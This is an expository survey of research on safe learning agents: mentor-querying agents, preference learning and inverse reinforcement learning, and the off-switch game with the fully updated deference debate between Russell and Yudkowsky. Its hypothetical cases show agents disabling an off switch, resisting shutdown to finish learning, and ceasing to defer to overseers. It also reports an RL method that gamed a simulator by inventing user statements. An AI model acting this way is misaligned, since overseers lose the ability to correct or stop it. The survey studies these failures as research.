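With γ = 0.9, a session at step one million has a 1 percent chance of starting and lasts about 23 steps, so mentors are in control roughly a fifth of the time. At step one billion, their share is about 3 percent. The total number of steps in sessions grows as T^(2/3)·ln T.

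Low expectations lead to only a limited number of interventions. If the true environment has prior probability w and never gives a negative reward, the expected number over the agent's whole run is at most

(L/(1 − γ))·ln(1/w).

For L = 999, γ = 0.9 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this is about 690,000. An agent using the Solomonoff prior remains uncertain about the distant future, but that matters little here because the agent discounts future rewards and mainly needs to be confident about the next few dozen steps.

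Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent performs nearly as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, though this leaves out constants and a factor that grows more slowly than any power of T. The comparison applies to mentors that the agent has a reasonable chance of choosing. It assumes the mentor takes over from the agent's present position, so it doesn't count harm that has already happened.

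A separate safety theorem covers that harm. Let E be any event that a computer program can recognise from the agent's history and its latest action, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. There is a constant C such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C),

the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so.

The proof relies on the breadth of the prior, which includes, for every simple event E, a world that behaves exactly like the true one until E first happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. The agent can't rule out this world before E happens, because until then both worlds make the same predictions. It therefore keeps assigning a probability of at least roughly 2^(−K(E)−C) to E leading to disaster. If L is large enough, even this small probability lowers the expected value of completing E to −1, so the agent won't take an action that does so. This also works for a catastrophe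 that nobody has told the agent about, as long as a short enough program could describe it.

Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L needed to prevent it. Ignoring the constant C, an event with a 20-bit description requires L to be about a million, and the bound on interventions rises from 690,000 to about 730 million. The protection also weakens if mentors cause E often enough, because the agent learns that E doesn't lead to disaster and may begin to cause it too.

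The agent avoids beneficial new events as well as harmful ones. It may be unable to do a task simply because the task requires better performance than any mentor can achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent can't be computed exactly, and that it might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### When the mentor is wrong or absent

These agents ask for help because they are unsure how the world works, although an agent may also defer because it is unsure what its overseers want. Their guarantees require different things of the mentor:

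| Result | What the mentor must do | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Give correct answers, apart from random noise in some versions | Accurate predictions whenever it makes one |
| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take the best action | Nearly the best possible reward |
| Plaut and colleagues | Follow one fixed rule from a known set | Nearly the mentor's reward |
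| Ebtekar and Cohen | Never cause the event that the agent should avoid | Nearly the best mentor's reward or more, on most steps |

Kosoy's advisor needs little skill but must be very cautious. If the advisor takes a fatal action, the agent may fall into the trap immediately, because the environment responds to the advisor's action as it would to the agent's own. The agent could also conclude that similar actions are safe elsewhere, because its safety check assumes the advisor never enters a trap. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Kosoy described a later version that allows the advisor a small probability of such errors.

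Plaut and colleagues only require the agent to match the mentor's performance, so the mentor doesn't have to be good. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe in 5 percent of runs, the guarantee allows the agent to cause one slightly more often. Inconsistent advice is a bigger problem, because if the mentor treats identical cases differently on different days, no fixed rule predicts every answer. The number of errors in the first reduction can then grow roughly as the square root of the number of answers instead of its logarithm, which Plaut and colleagues note is too fast for the final result.

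With Golden Handcuffs, one careless mentor can remove the protection. The theorem guarantees only that the agent won't be the *first* to cause an event, and scheduled exploration eventually gives each mentor a turn. Adding mentors can improve the agent's performance, because it learns to match the best one, but each is another person or system that must never cause the catastrophe. A mentor who acts safely in familiar conditions may also have to take over in a situation the agent created, and may not know what to do.

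All these results assume that the mentor answers as soon as the agent asks. If nobody is available, the agent has to act without advice or wait, and waiting is not always safe. A car, for example, can't stop in the fast lane of a motorway to wait for an answer. Designers could give the agent a fallback action, but they would need to know beforehand that it is safe wherever the agent might need it. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn from bad but survivable experiences, much as someone who has had food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Their present theory doesn't cover this, because its agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

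## An assistant that learns what its user wants

The agents that ask a mentor are unsure how the world works, but an assistant may know that well and still be unsure what its user wants. Suppose an assistant books hotels for a woman who travels often. It knows every hotel's price, location and reviews, but not how much she would pay for a quiet room. To find out, it can show her two hotels and ask which she prefers, or study her past bookings.

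### Noisy comparisons

People don't always choose the option they like better, because they overlook things or waver between near-equals. The *Bradley–Terry model* describes this with one number per option. If r(a) and r(b) measure how much the user likes hotels a and b, she chooses a with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

She chooses at random between two hotels that she likes equally. If she values one hotel 0.41 more than the other, she chooses it 60 percent of the time, and if she values it 2.2 more, she chooses it 90 percent of the time. These differences add up, so if she chooses A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time, she chooses A over C 69 percent of the time.

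If the user picks the better hotel 90 percent of the time, the assistant can ask three times and go with the majority, and it will be wrong in fewer than 3 percent of cases. If she picks it only 60 percent of the time, the assistant has to ask 67 times to keep the chance of error below 5 percent, which takes two weeks at five questions a day. An assistant that knows the 60 percent figure can stop as soon as one hotel leads by eight choices, after 37 questions on average.

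These counts are calculated as if each answer were independent of the earlier ones. A real user who is asked the same question again remembers her last answer and either repeats it or loses patience, so the assistant has to test the same preference on different pairs of hotels.

Now suppose the assistant must learn her full ranking of 100 hotels. There are 100! possible orders, or about 2⁵²⁵. In the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of the remaining orders, so the assistant needs at least 525 answers even if she never errs. 573 answers are enough if it adds hotels to the ranked list one at a time. It compares each new hotel with the one in the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where the new hotel belongs, and so on. For K items, both numbers grow as K log K.

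Random questions are much less efficient. Two hotels that are next to each other in the final ranking rank above or below all the same other hotels, so only a direct comparison can put them in order. An assistant that picked pairs at random, without repeating any, would have to ask about roughly 4,900 of the 4,950 pairs on average before it had compared every pair of neighbours.

Errors in the user's answers raise the minimum further. An answer that is right 90 percent of the time provides at most 0.53 bits of information, compared with one bit from a reliable yes or no, so the assistant needs at least 990 answers. At 60 percent, an answer provides 0.029 bits and the minimum rises to about 18,000 answers, which would take ten years to collect at five a day. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the hardest options to rank are those she likes almost equally, and ranking them wrongly does her little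 harm.

### Well-chosen questions

An assistant rarely needs a separate number for each hotel. If her liking depends on a few features, such as price, noise and distance from the station, it only has to learn how much each one matters. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn d such weights while they act in a Markov decision process. In each round, the agent fits the weights to all answers so far, draws a random set of weights from around that estimate, and finds a good strategy for them. It then asks a person to compare one run of this strategy with one run of the previous strategy. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret over T rounds is at most

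√(κd³T).

Here κ is 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the person picks the better run when the difference between the two runs is as large as possible. κ is about 11 for p = 0.9 and about 1,000 for p = 0.999. When the person's choice is almost certain in advance, we learn very little from it about how large the difference is.

With five features and κ = 11, the bound on the average loss falls to 0.1 after about 140,000 comparisons. That is a high standard, since a person comparing two runs that differ by 0.1 would choose the better one only 52.5 percent of the time. The number of comparisons is also an upper bound, so fewer may be enough.

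A second version of the method collects a batch of runs and selects the pairs whose comparison would reduce the remaining uncertainty most. Comparing two hotels that differ only in price, for example, does not show how much the user cares about noise. Several people can also compare pairs from a batch at the same time. In experiments, this version did about as well as the first with significantly fewer comparisons.

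### Fresh comparisons and a reference strategy

Developers train language models on large numbers of comparisons, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators pick which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Usually a penalty keeps the model close to a *reference strategy*, typically the model as it was before this stage.

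Annotators can compare responses from the original model or from the latest version. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) show that this choice can greatly change the number of comparisons needed. Let the *coverage* factor C be how many times more the relevant features vary among the target model's responses than among the original model's. C is large when good responses have features that the original model rarely produces. To come within ε of the target, a method that uses only the original model's responses needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. A method that generates new responses after each update needs about C·ln(1/ε), because each update brings the model closer to the target and makes the next batch more informative. With C = 100,000 and ε = 0.01, that is a billion comparisons against 460,000,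 ignoring constants.

The logarithmic formula can hold only while poor coverage is the main obstacle, because estimating a number to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² noisy answers, even with ideal responses to compare.

The penalty for leaving the reference strategy also speeds up learning. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, consider an agent that maximises

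expected reward − (1/η)·KL(π, π₀),

where π is the agent's strategy, π₀ is the reference strategy, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best strategy never makes a response more than e^η times as likely, or less than e^(−η) times as likely, as the reference strategy does. The agent therefore keeps producing every kind of response that the reference model produces, and it can act on its current estimates without any special exploration.

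Errors in its reward estimates also do less harm. The best strategy changes smoothly with the estimated rewards, so the loss from a small error is proportional to the square of the error. Since errors shrink as 1/√n after n comparisons, the loss shrinks as 1/n. The agent therefore needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons instead of the usual 1/ε², and its regret grows as ln T instead of √T. These bounds contain the factor e^η, which is about 2.7 for η = 1 and 22,000 for η = 10.

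However, the agent learns quickly only because its target is close to where it started. Suppose the reference model uses bullet points in 1 percent of its responses, and a user prefers them as strongly as the reward scale allows. With η = 1, the best strategy under the penalty uses them 2.7 percent of the time. With η = 5, it uses them 60 percent of the time, but the factor in the bounds is 148.

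### Sources that disagree or err

Comparisons often come from several annotators, experts or automated judges, who may each be off in their own way. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, give each of M sources an error budget ω. In every episode, a source's probability of preferring one run may differ from the ideal probability, and these differences may add up to at most ω over T episodes. Their method has regret of order

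√(T/M) + ω,

and no method can do better by more than constants and logarithms.

With 10,000 episodes and ω = 50, the regret is about 100 with four sources and still 60 with a hundred. More sources average out random mistakes but not errors they may share, such as a preference for long answers. The budget of 50 is also small, allowing an average deviation of half a percentage point. If a source is always off by five points, ω is 500 after 10,000 episodes and keeps growing in proportion to T, so the bound on the average loss never falls below 0.05.

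The method gives less weight to comparisons where such errors could do the most damage. If the agent instead treats all answers as unbiased, its regret can be on the order of ω√T, which in the example is 5,000, half of the maximum.

### Five questions for a new user

An assistant that meets a new user can start from what it knows about other people. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, tested this idea on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social problems. Each problem had the same correct answer for every user, but users differed in how they wanted it explained. Each area had 100 problems, with 50 simulated users per problem. The assistant could ask about 15 criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, and a typical user cared about only two to four of them. The assistant asked five questions, predicted the user's whole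 profile of preferences and passed it to a language model, which wrote the answer. The same model judged how well the answer suited the user.

The method, CAPE, first learns from complete profiles of other users which preferences tend to go together. After each answer, it updates its probabilities for the current user's preferences and asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. When one user strongly rejected a conversational tone, CAPE next asked about formal definitions, which that user wanted. It asked another user, who liked a conversational tone, about humour instead.

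On a scale where 0 is an answer written without any knowledge of the user and 100 an answer written with the full profile, the averages over the four areas were:

| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8 |
| Average preferences of other users | 0 | 75.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5 |

The five questions gained the assistant only about five points over assuming that the user was average. Most of its knowledge came from the prior, which in each area was based on 80 training problems with 50 users each. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations between preferences, asking more questions improved very little on assuming an average user.

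The reinforcement learning method did worse because it had to learn from a single score at the end of each conversation. An assistant can ask about five of 15 criteria in 360,360 different sequences, and the score doesn't show which question helped. On the mathematical problems, the method ended up asking every user the same questions. When Bose and colleagues made the simulated users more talkative, the method learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulator accepted them.

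Unlike these simulated users, a real user might answer inconsistently or change her mind. A user whose tastes don't follow the usual pattern also gains less from a prior based on other people, and five questions may be too few to reveal that she is unusual.

### What a demonstration shows

The assistant can study what its user already does instead of asking her. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes demonstrations of good behaviour and infers the rewards that would explain them. The person who gives the demonstrations is called the *expert*, even if her only expertise is in what she wants.

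Many rewards explain the same behaviour. If the user always books hotel A when B is also available, then A is worth at least as much to her as B, but the difference could be tiny or huge. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because every choice is then equally good. Researchers therefore often try to find the *feasible set*, which contains all rewards that make the expert's strategy optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit formula for it. A reward is in the set if

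r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V_{h+1}(s′) − A_h(s, a),

where V_h(s) can be any value for being in state s at step h, and V is zero after the last step. A_h(s, a) is zero for actions that the expert takes and can be any penalty of zero or more for the others.

The formula contains the transition probabilities P, so the agent has to know what the expert's actions lead to. A traveller who always takes a taxi from the airport may like taxis, or the last train may leave before the plane lands. Metelli and colleagues count how many times the agent must test actions in the environment to find the feasible set, assuming that it already knows the expert's strategy. The set it finds is accurate to within ε if every reward in the true set is within ε of one in the estimated set, and the reverse. In the worst case, this takes on the order of

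(H³SA/ε²)·(S + ln(1/δ))

tests, and testing every action equally often is enough to match this bound up to logarithms. With 20 states, two actions, 20 steps, rewards between −1 and 1, ε = 0.1 and 99 percent confidence, the lower bound is about 200,000 tests, while the upper bound is about 70 billion. The factor S² appears here for the same reason as in reward-free exploration, since the agent's estimates have to be good enough for any reward. An earlier result, by Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a lower bound of order S ln S for finding a single reward that reproduces the expert's strategy.

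If the agent doesn't know the expert's strategy, it also needs demonstrations, and it may need one from every state. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove this in *Reward Compatibility* with a one-step example. In each state, the expert chooses between action 1, which has the same unknown reward θ everywhere, and action 2, which has a reward of 0. If she always chooses action 1, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If she chooses action 2 in even one state, both actions must be equally good, so θ has to be 0. If the agent has seen her choose only action 1, it can't tell which case applies until it has seen her choice in every state. With a million states, it would then need a million demonstrations, even though it has only one number to learn. The same holds for a suboptimal expert whose total reward falls short of the best possible by an amount within a known range.

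This result depends on the strict definition of the feasible set, which excludes a reward because of a single exception. Lazzati and colleagues propose instead to measure how badly a reward fits by how far the expert falls short of the best possible result under that reward. Suppose someone eats a muffin when cake is also available. The feasible set excludes both a reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, which is nearly right, and a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, which is badly wrong.

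In the example with a million states, one exception lowers the expert's average reward by at most a millionth. To estimate the expert's shortfall under one candidate reward to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence, the agent needs to see her choices in only about 185 randomly chosen states, however many states there are. For longer tasks, Lazzati and colleagues give a method that checks whether a proposed reward fits. When rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, the number of episodes the method needs in the environment doesn't depend on the number of states.

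*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) shows that demonstrations by less skilled people can narrow the feasible set. An optimal expert who chooses action 1 reveals that it is at least as good as action 2. If a second person chooses action 2, and the agent knows that this person loses at most 0.1 by doing so, then action 1 is better by at most 0.1. The second person's demonstrations help only if they differ from the expert's and the agent knows how good that person is. The agent also needs more data, especially if the second person rarely takes some actions.

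### Goals that no amount of feedback reveals

Some ambiguity about what the user wants remains even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions can't be distinguished using different kinds of feedback, and when this matters for their intended use.

The assistant can sometimes choose well without knowing the exact rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding 5 to every hotel's reward changes neither the user's choices nor which hotel the assistant should book.

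Other differences do matter. If the user never makes mistakes, the assistant can learn from her choices that she prefers A to B and B to C, but not by how much. Suppose it can book B now or join a waiting list that leads to A or C with equal chances. The right decision depends on whether B's value to her is closer to A's or to C's, which the assistant can't learn from any number of error-free comparisons between single hotels. If she errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, it can learn this from her mistakes, because she more often picks the wrong hotel when she likes the two almost equally.

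The difference between two goals may also appear only in new circumstances. If the hotel nearest the station has always been the cheapest, the user's bookings are equally likely whether she cares about distance or price. When a cheaper hotel opens on the edge of town, the assistant can't tell from those bookings which hotel she would prefer.

A deeper problem arises when people act against their own goals. The user says she wants to save money but keeps booking expensive hotels. She may really prefer comfort, or she may want to save and give in to temptation late at night. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. At least three extreme explanations always fit everything a person does:

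- She is perfectly rational, and her goal is to do exactly what she does.
- She has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst way to pursue it.
- She has no goals, and her behaviour is pure habit.

A simplicity prior, which favours short explanations, can help the assistant predict her next booking, but it gives no reason to divide her behaviour into goals and mistakes in the realistic way. Each of these three explanations is only slightly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account has to specify both her goals and her weaknesses, and together they must produce the same behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the other three and may well be longer.

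### Ways to narrow the possibilities

The argument applies to an agent that assumes nothing about how people err, and in practice designers always assume something. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, people choose the better option more often than not, which excludes someone who always picks the worst. Given this assumption, enough comparisons determine the rewards up to a constant. But the assumption may be wrong. If the user often just takes the first hotel on the list, and the assistant lists expensive ones first, more data will make the assistant more confident that she likes expensive hotels.

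Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, describe several ways researchers deal with the ambiguity. Some add a rule for choosing one reward from the feasible set, such as the one that makes the expert's actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the rule may have nothing to do with what the expert wants. Others gather more information, using either other kinds of feedback, such as comparisons, or demonstrations in several environments. A few bookings in a city where the nearest hotel is expensive would show whether the user cares about price or distance. But varied environments don't rule out the three extreme explanations, which can fit her behaviour in every environment.

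The assistant may also not need to know the user's exact goal. If the same hotel is best under every reward that fits her behaviour, it can book that hotel without knowing which reward is right. The uncertainty matters only when the best hotel depends on which reward is right, and then the assistant can ask her or leave her a chance to correct it.

### Preferences that change

So far we have assumed that the user's tastes stay the same. If they drift, old answers become misleading, and the assistant has to balance having enough data against having recent data. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014), Besbes, Gur and Zeevi limit this drift with a *variation budget* V. They take the largest change in any option's average reward from each round to the next, and require that these changes add up to at most V over all rounds. The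 same budget allows either a slow drift or a few sudden jumps.

Regret now compares the agent with a strategy that always uses whichever option is best at the time. As *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) reports, a near-optimal method has worst-case regret of order

V^(1/3)·T^(2/3)

over T rounds. A simple calculation gives the same rate. Suppose the agent forgets everything and starts again every B rounds. Leaving out constants and the number of options, learning costs it about √B in each of T/B blocks, or T/√B in total. Drift within the blocks costs up to about BV. The two costs are equal when B = (T/V)^(2/3), and each is then V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

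If V stays fixed while T grows, the average loss goes to zero. But a user's tastes may keep changing for as long as she uses the assistant. If the average reward can shift by v in every round, then V = vT, and the average loss stays at about v^(1/3) however long the assistant runs. Suppose the user's rating of a type of hotel, on a scale from 0 to 1, can shift by 0.001 per trip. The assistant should then start again about every 100 trips, or every two years if she takes 50 trips a year, and its average loss stays near 0.1 in the worst case. The loss would halve if her tastes changed one-eighth as much per trip. If she travelled twice as often while her tastes changed at the same yearly rate, the loss would fall by only about a fifth.

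Wei and Srivastava (2021) proved in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that regular restarts achieve the best possible order of regret. Two less abrupt methods also achieve it. One uses only the most recent results, and the other gradually reduces the weight of old ones.

Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that an agent needs fewer trials to estimate rewards when they have little noise, but still has to keep checking options that may have improved since it last tried them. For example, if the assistant always books the kind of hotel that the user rated highest last year, her ratings may stay high even after she has come to prefer apartments with a kitchen.

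## An agent with an off switch

Suppose the user of the hotel-booking assistant can switch it off. An assistant with a fixed goal, such as booking as many trips as possible, has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't book anything while switched off. An assistant that is trying to do what the user wants, but isn't sure what that is, can treat her use of the switch as evidence that its plan was bad. This gives it a reason to leave the switch alone, but that reason weakens as the assistant learns what she wants.

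### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. An agent has a plan whose value to its overseer is U. The overseer knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution for it. The agent can do one of three things:

- *Act:* carry out the plan without asking, which is worth U.
- *Stop:* switch itself off, which is worth 0.
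- *Defer:* propose the plan and wait. The overseer either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

An overseer who makes no mistakes allows the plan if its value, U, is positive and switches the agent off if U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent trying to maximise U never expects to lose by deferring to such an overseer, and expects to gain if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

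*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) recounts an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. The assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60 percent chance that the user approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking.

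If the range is −10 to 90 instead, the assistant is 90 percent sure that she will like the hotel. Acting is now worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the assistant still gains by deferring, but only by 0.5.

The gain from waiting depends on how the overseer's decision is related to U. If the switch went off at random, as in a power cut, the agent would learn nothing about its plan by waiting, and at least one of acting or stopping would always be as good as waiting.

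### How learning removes the reason to defer

The *value of deferring* is how much more the agent expects from deferring than from the better of its other two choices. Suppose the agent's posterior for U is a bell curve with a positive mean m and standard deviation s. If it didn't defer, the agent would act and expect m. Deferring changes the result only when U is negative, and it then saves the overseer a loss of −U. The value of deferring is the average saving over all cases, where the saving is −U if U is negative and zero otherwise.

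Write U as m + sZ, where Z follows a standard bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. U is negative when Z is below −m/s. Let φ be the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) the chance that Z is below x. The constant part, −m, contributes −m·Φ(−m/s) to the average. The other part, −sZ, contributes s·φ(m/s), because the integral of −zφ(z) up to any point is the height of the curve there. The value of deferring is therefore

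s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s).

Now suppose each observation shows U with a random error of typical size 1, and the agent had no useful information before. After n observations, the spread is 1/√n. If the estimate stays at the same m throughout, the formula gives:

| Observations | Value of deferring, m = 1 | Value of deferring, m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.0042 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.00013 | 0.089 |
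| 16 | 0.0000018 | 0.058 |

The agent's uncertainty shrinks to a quarter between the first observation and the sixteenth, while the value of deferring, with m = 1, shrinks by a factor of about 47,000. The agent still doesn't know exactly how good the plan is, but it is nearly certain that the plan is better than nothing, which is all it could learn from the switch. The value of deferring falls roughly as e^(−nm²/2), an exponential decrease like that in the chance of picking the wrong treatment.

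The agent defers for longer when m is smaller. If m is ten times smaller, the agent needs a hundred times as many observations to become equally sure that the plan is good. When m = 0, the value of deferring is 0.4/√n, which shrinks only as fast as the uncertainty. An agent therefore keeps its reason to defer longest on decisions where the benefit and the harm look almost equal, and loses it fastest where it expects a large benefit, even though a mistake there may also be large.

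### When asking has a cost or the overseer makes mistakes

In the game, there is no penalty for asking. Suppose instead that asking reduces the payoff by 0.001, perhaps because the user has to read a message. With m = 1, this penalty is a thousandth of the plan's expected value, but after six observations it exceeds the value of deferring, and the agent acts alone. With m = 0.1, this happens after about 300 observations. At five observations a day, the agent stops asking after just over a day in the first case and about two months in the second. Making it easier to ask helps surprisingly little. If the penalty falls to 0.000001, the agent with m = 1 stops asking after 17 observations instead of six.

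Mistakes by the overseer have a similar effect. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calculates the value of deferring for any beliefs and any error rates. In the simplest case, the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Each mistake either blocks a good plan or lets a bad one through, which lowers the payoff by the absolute value of U. Mistakes therefore reduce the value of deferring by e times the average absolute value of U.

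In Russell's first example, the average size of U is 26 and the value of deferring is 8, so the assistant should ask as long as the user is wrong less than 31 percent of the time. In the second example, the average size is 41 and the value of deferring is only 0.5, and Neth calculates that an error rate of about 1.2 percent is enough for the assistant to book without asking. For the bell curve with m = 1, after one observation the agent stops deferring to anyone who errs more than once in 14 decisions. The threshold falls to once in 240 after four observations, once in 7,900 after nine, and once in 560,000 after sixteen, which no human overseer is likely to meet.

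Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a more forgiving kind of error, in which the overseer rarely gets important decisions wrong. The overseer allows the plan with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), as in the Bradley–Terry model, where a larger β means more mistakes. For a bell-curve posterior, the value of deferring is then

s²·D − |m|·C.

Here D measures how strongly the overseer's approval responds to the plan's true value, and C is the chance that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. As the agent learns, s² goes to zero and only the loss remains, so the agent eventually stops deferring even to a rather good overseer. This is sometimes desirable, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

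Designers might try to keep the agent deferring for longer by making it treat its observations as less reliable than they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the agent's incentive to ask but makes it less useful. In their simulations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Excessive uncertainty reduced that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from.

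### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game also assumes that the agent can learn about U only from the overseer's use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide. In the first hotel example, if the assistant could learn U from the user's old emails, it would expect the same 18 without giving her a chance to stop it.

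Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed this into a general objection, the *problem of fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an agent that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The agent starts making blue paperclips, and someone rushes to switch it off. It now thinks people are equally likely to want red paperclips or yellow staples, so it expects to achieve half of what is possible if it guesses. If people would achieve 70 percent by themselves after switching it off, being off is better than guessing. But the agent expects to achieve nearly 100 percent by resisting, finding out which of the two people want, and making it.

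If the agent can foresee that it will soon know enough, it has a reason to protect itself before it finishes learning. And if people want neither paperclips nor staples, more learning only makes the agent more certain of a wrong answer.

The off-switch game leaves out part of this problem because it lasts only one round. As Freedman and Gleave (2022) note in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an agent that is off can neither learn nor act later. Suppose the user will switch the hotel assistant off for good if she dislikes its first plan, and the assistant expects its later bookings to be worth F to her. In the first hotel example, acting is then worth 10 + F and deferring is worth 18 + 0.6F. If F is greater than 20, the assistant books without asking.

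Russell and MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the problem in an exchange printed with the 2022 article. One possible reply to the objection is that an agent that really knows what people want sometimes shouldn't defer, as with the toddler in the car. Russell argued that even a slightly wrong goal could be good enough, because people who get 99.9 percent of the possible value are probably still much better off than without the agent. This is true if "slightly wrong" is measured by the results, but a goal that resembles human wishes in most respects can still have terrible results if it leaves out something essential.

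Russell also argued that uncertainty is useful while it lasts, because an agent that starts with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Continuing to observe could also do harm, for example if the agent is blocking a railway line, so the agent has a reason to ask about that too. Yudkowsky answered that an agent doesn't need to be certain before it stops asking. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence that outweighs the drawbacks of getting it, and it can predict when that will happen. The figures above partly support both arguments. With m = 0.1, the agent has a reason to defer for hundreds of observations, but a small drawback to deferring is enough to remove that reason.

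Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody could correct. Russell objected that the paperclip example works only because the agent's prior gives zero probability to what people really want. Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule people currently know how to write would have this kind of flaw. He argued that after the agent had learned everything it considered worth learning, its goal would still be far from human values.

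Yudkowsky's point is hard to dismiss, because the value of deferring depends only on what the agent believes. Suppose a plan's true value is −1, but a flaw in the agent's model makes every observation look as if the value were 1. After 16 observations, the agent calculates that deferring is worth 0.0000018, the same as if the true value were 1. The overseer needs the switch most in this case, but the agent's uncertainty now gives the agent almost no reason not to disable it.

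### Growing confident in a wrong answer

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how such errors develop. In each round, a person orders the agent to take one of several actions, and the agent decides whether to obey. The person's preferences are again a weighted sum of features. The agent estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best under its estimate.

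If the agent's model is right, learning makes it less obedient and more useful. Milli and colleagues proved that the best such agent never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, and does better if the person ever makes mistakes. In their simulations, with ten actions and ten features, the agent obeyed less often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. People who made more mistakes eventually gained more from the agent's disobedience, but the agent took longer to learn their preferences.

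The results were different when the agent's model was wrong. If the model lacked features that mattered to the person, the agent disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. For example, a hotel assistant whose model leaves out noise can't explain why its user orders a quiet, expensive hotel, so it treats her order as a mistake and books a cheap room above a nightclub. Irrelevant extra features made the agent more obedient, and it still learned the right preferences eventually. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

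Milli and colleagues recommend that the agent use the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the set of weights that makes the person's orders most probable. An agent that uses this estimate obeys the first order as long as some possible weights would make that order the best choice. It also behaves the same way if it misjudges how often the person makes mistakes, because this error multiplies all the weights by the same number and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. An agent that averages over its posterior has neither property.

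Milli and colleagues use the first property to detect a wrong model. The agent obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their experiment. For each order, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it received. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks something, and the agent goes on obeying. In the simulations, this made agents whose models lacked features more useful and did not harm agents with a correct model.

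An agent can also be impossible to correct because of how it interprets people's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The person wants to build shape A, but the robot considers shape B more likely. At this stage, A requires a block at the side, while B allows one either at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person places blocks as if working alone, so it expects a block at the side with certainty under A and with a probability of one half under B. Seeing a block at the side therefore raises its probability for A from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 30 percent, the new probability is only 46 percent, and the robot continues with B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that B is right. Whenever the robot's initial probability for B is more than two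 thirds, no move by the person can prevent it from building the wrong shape.

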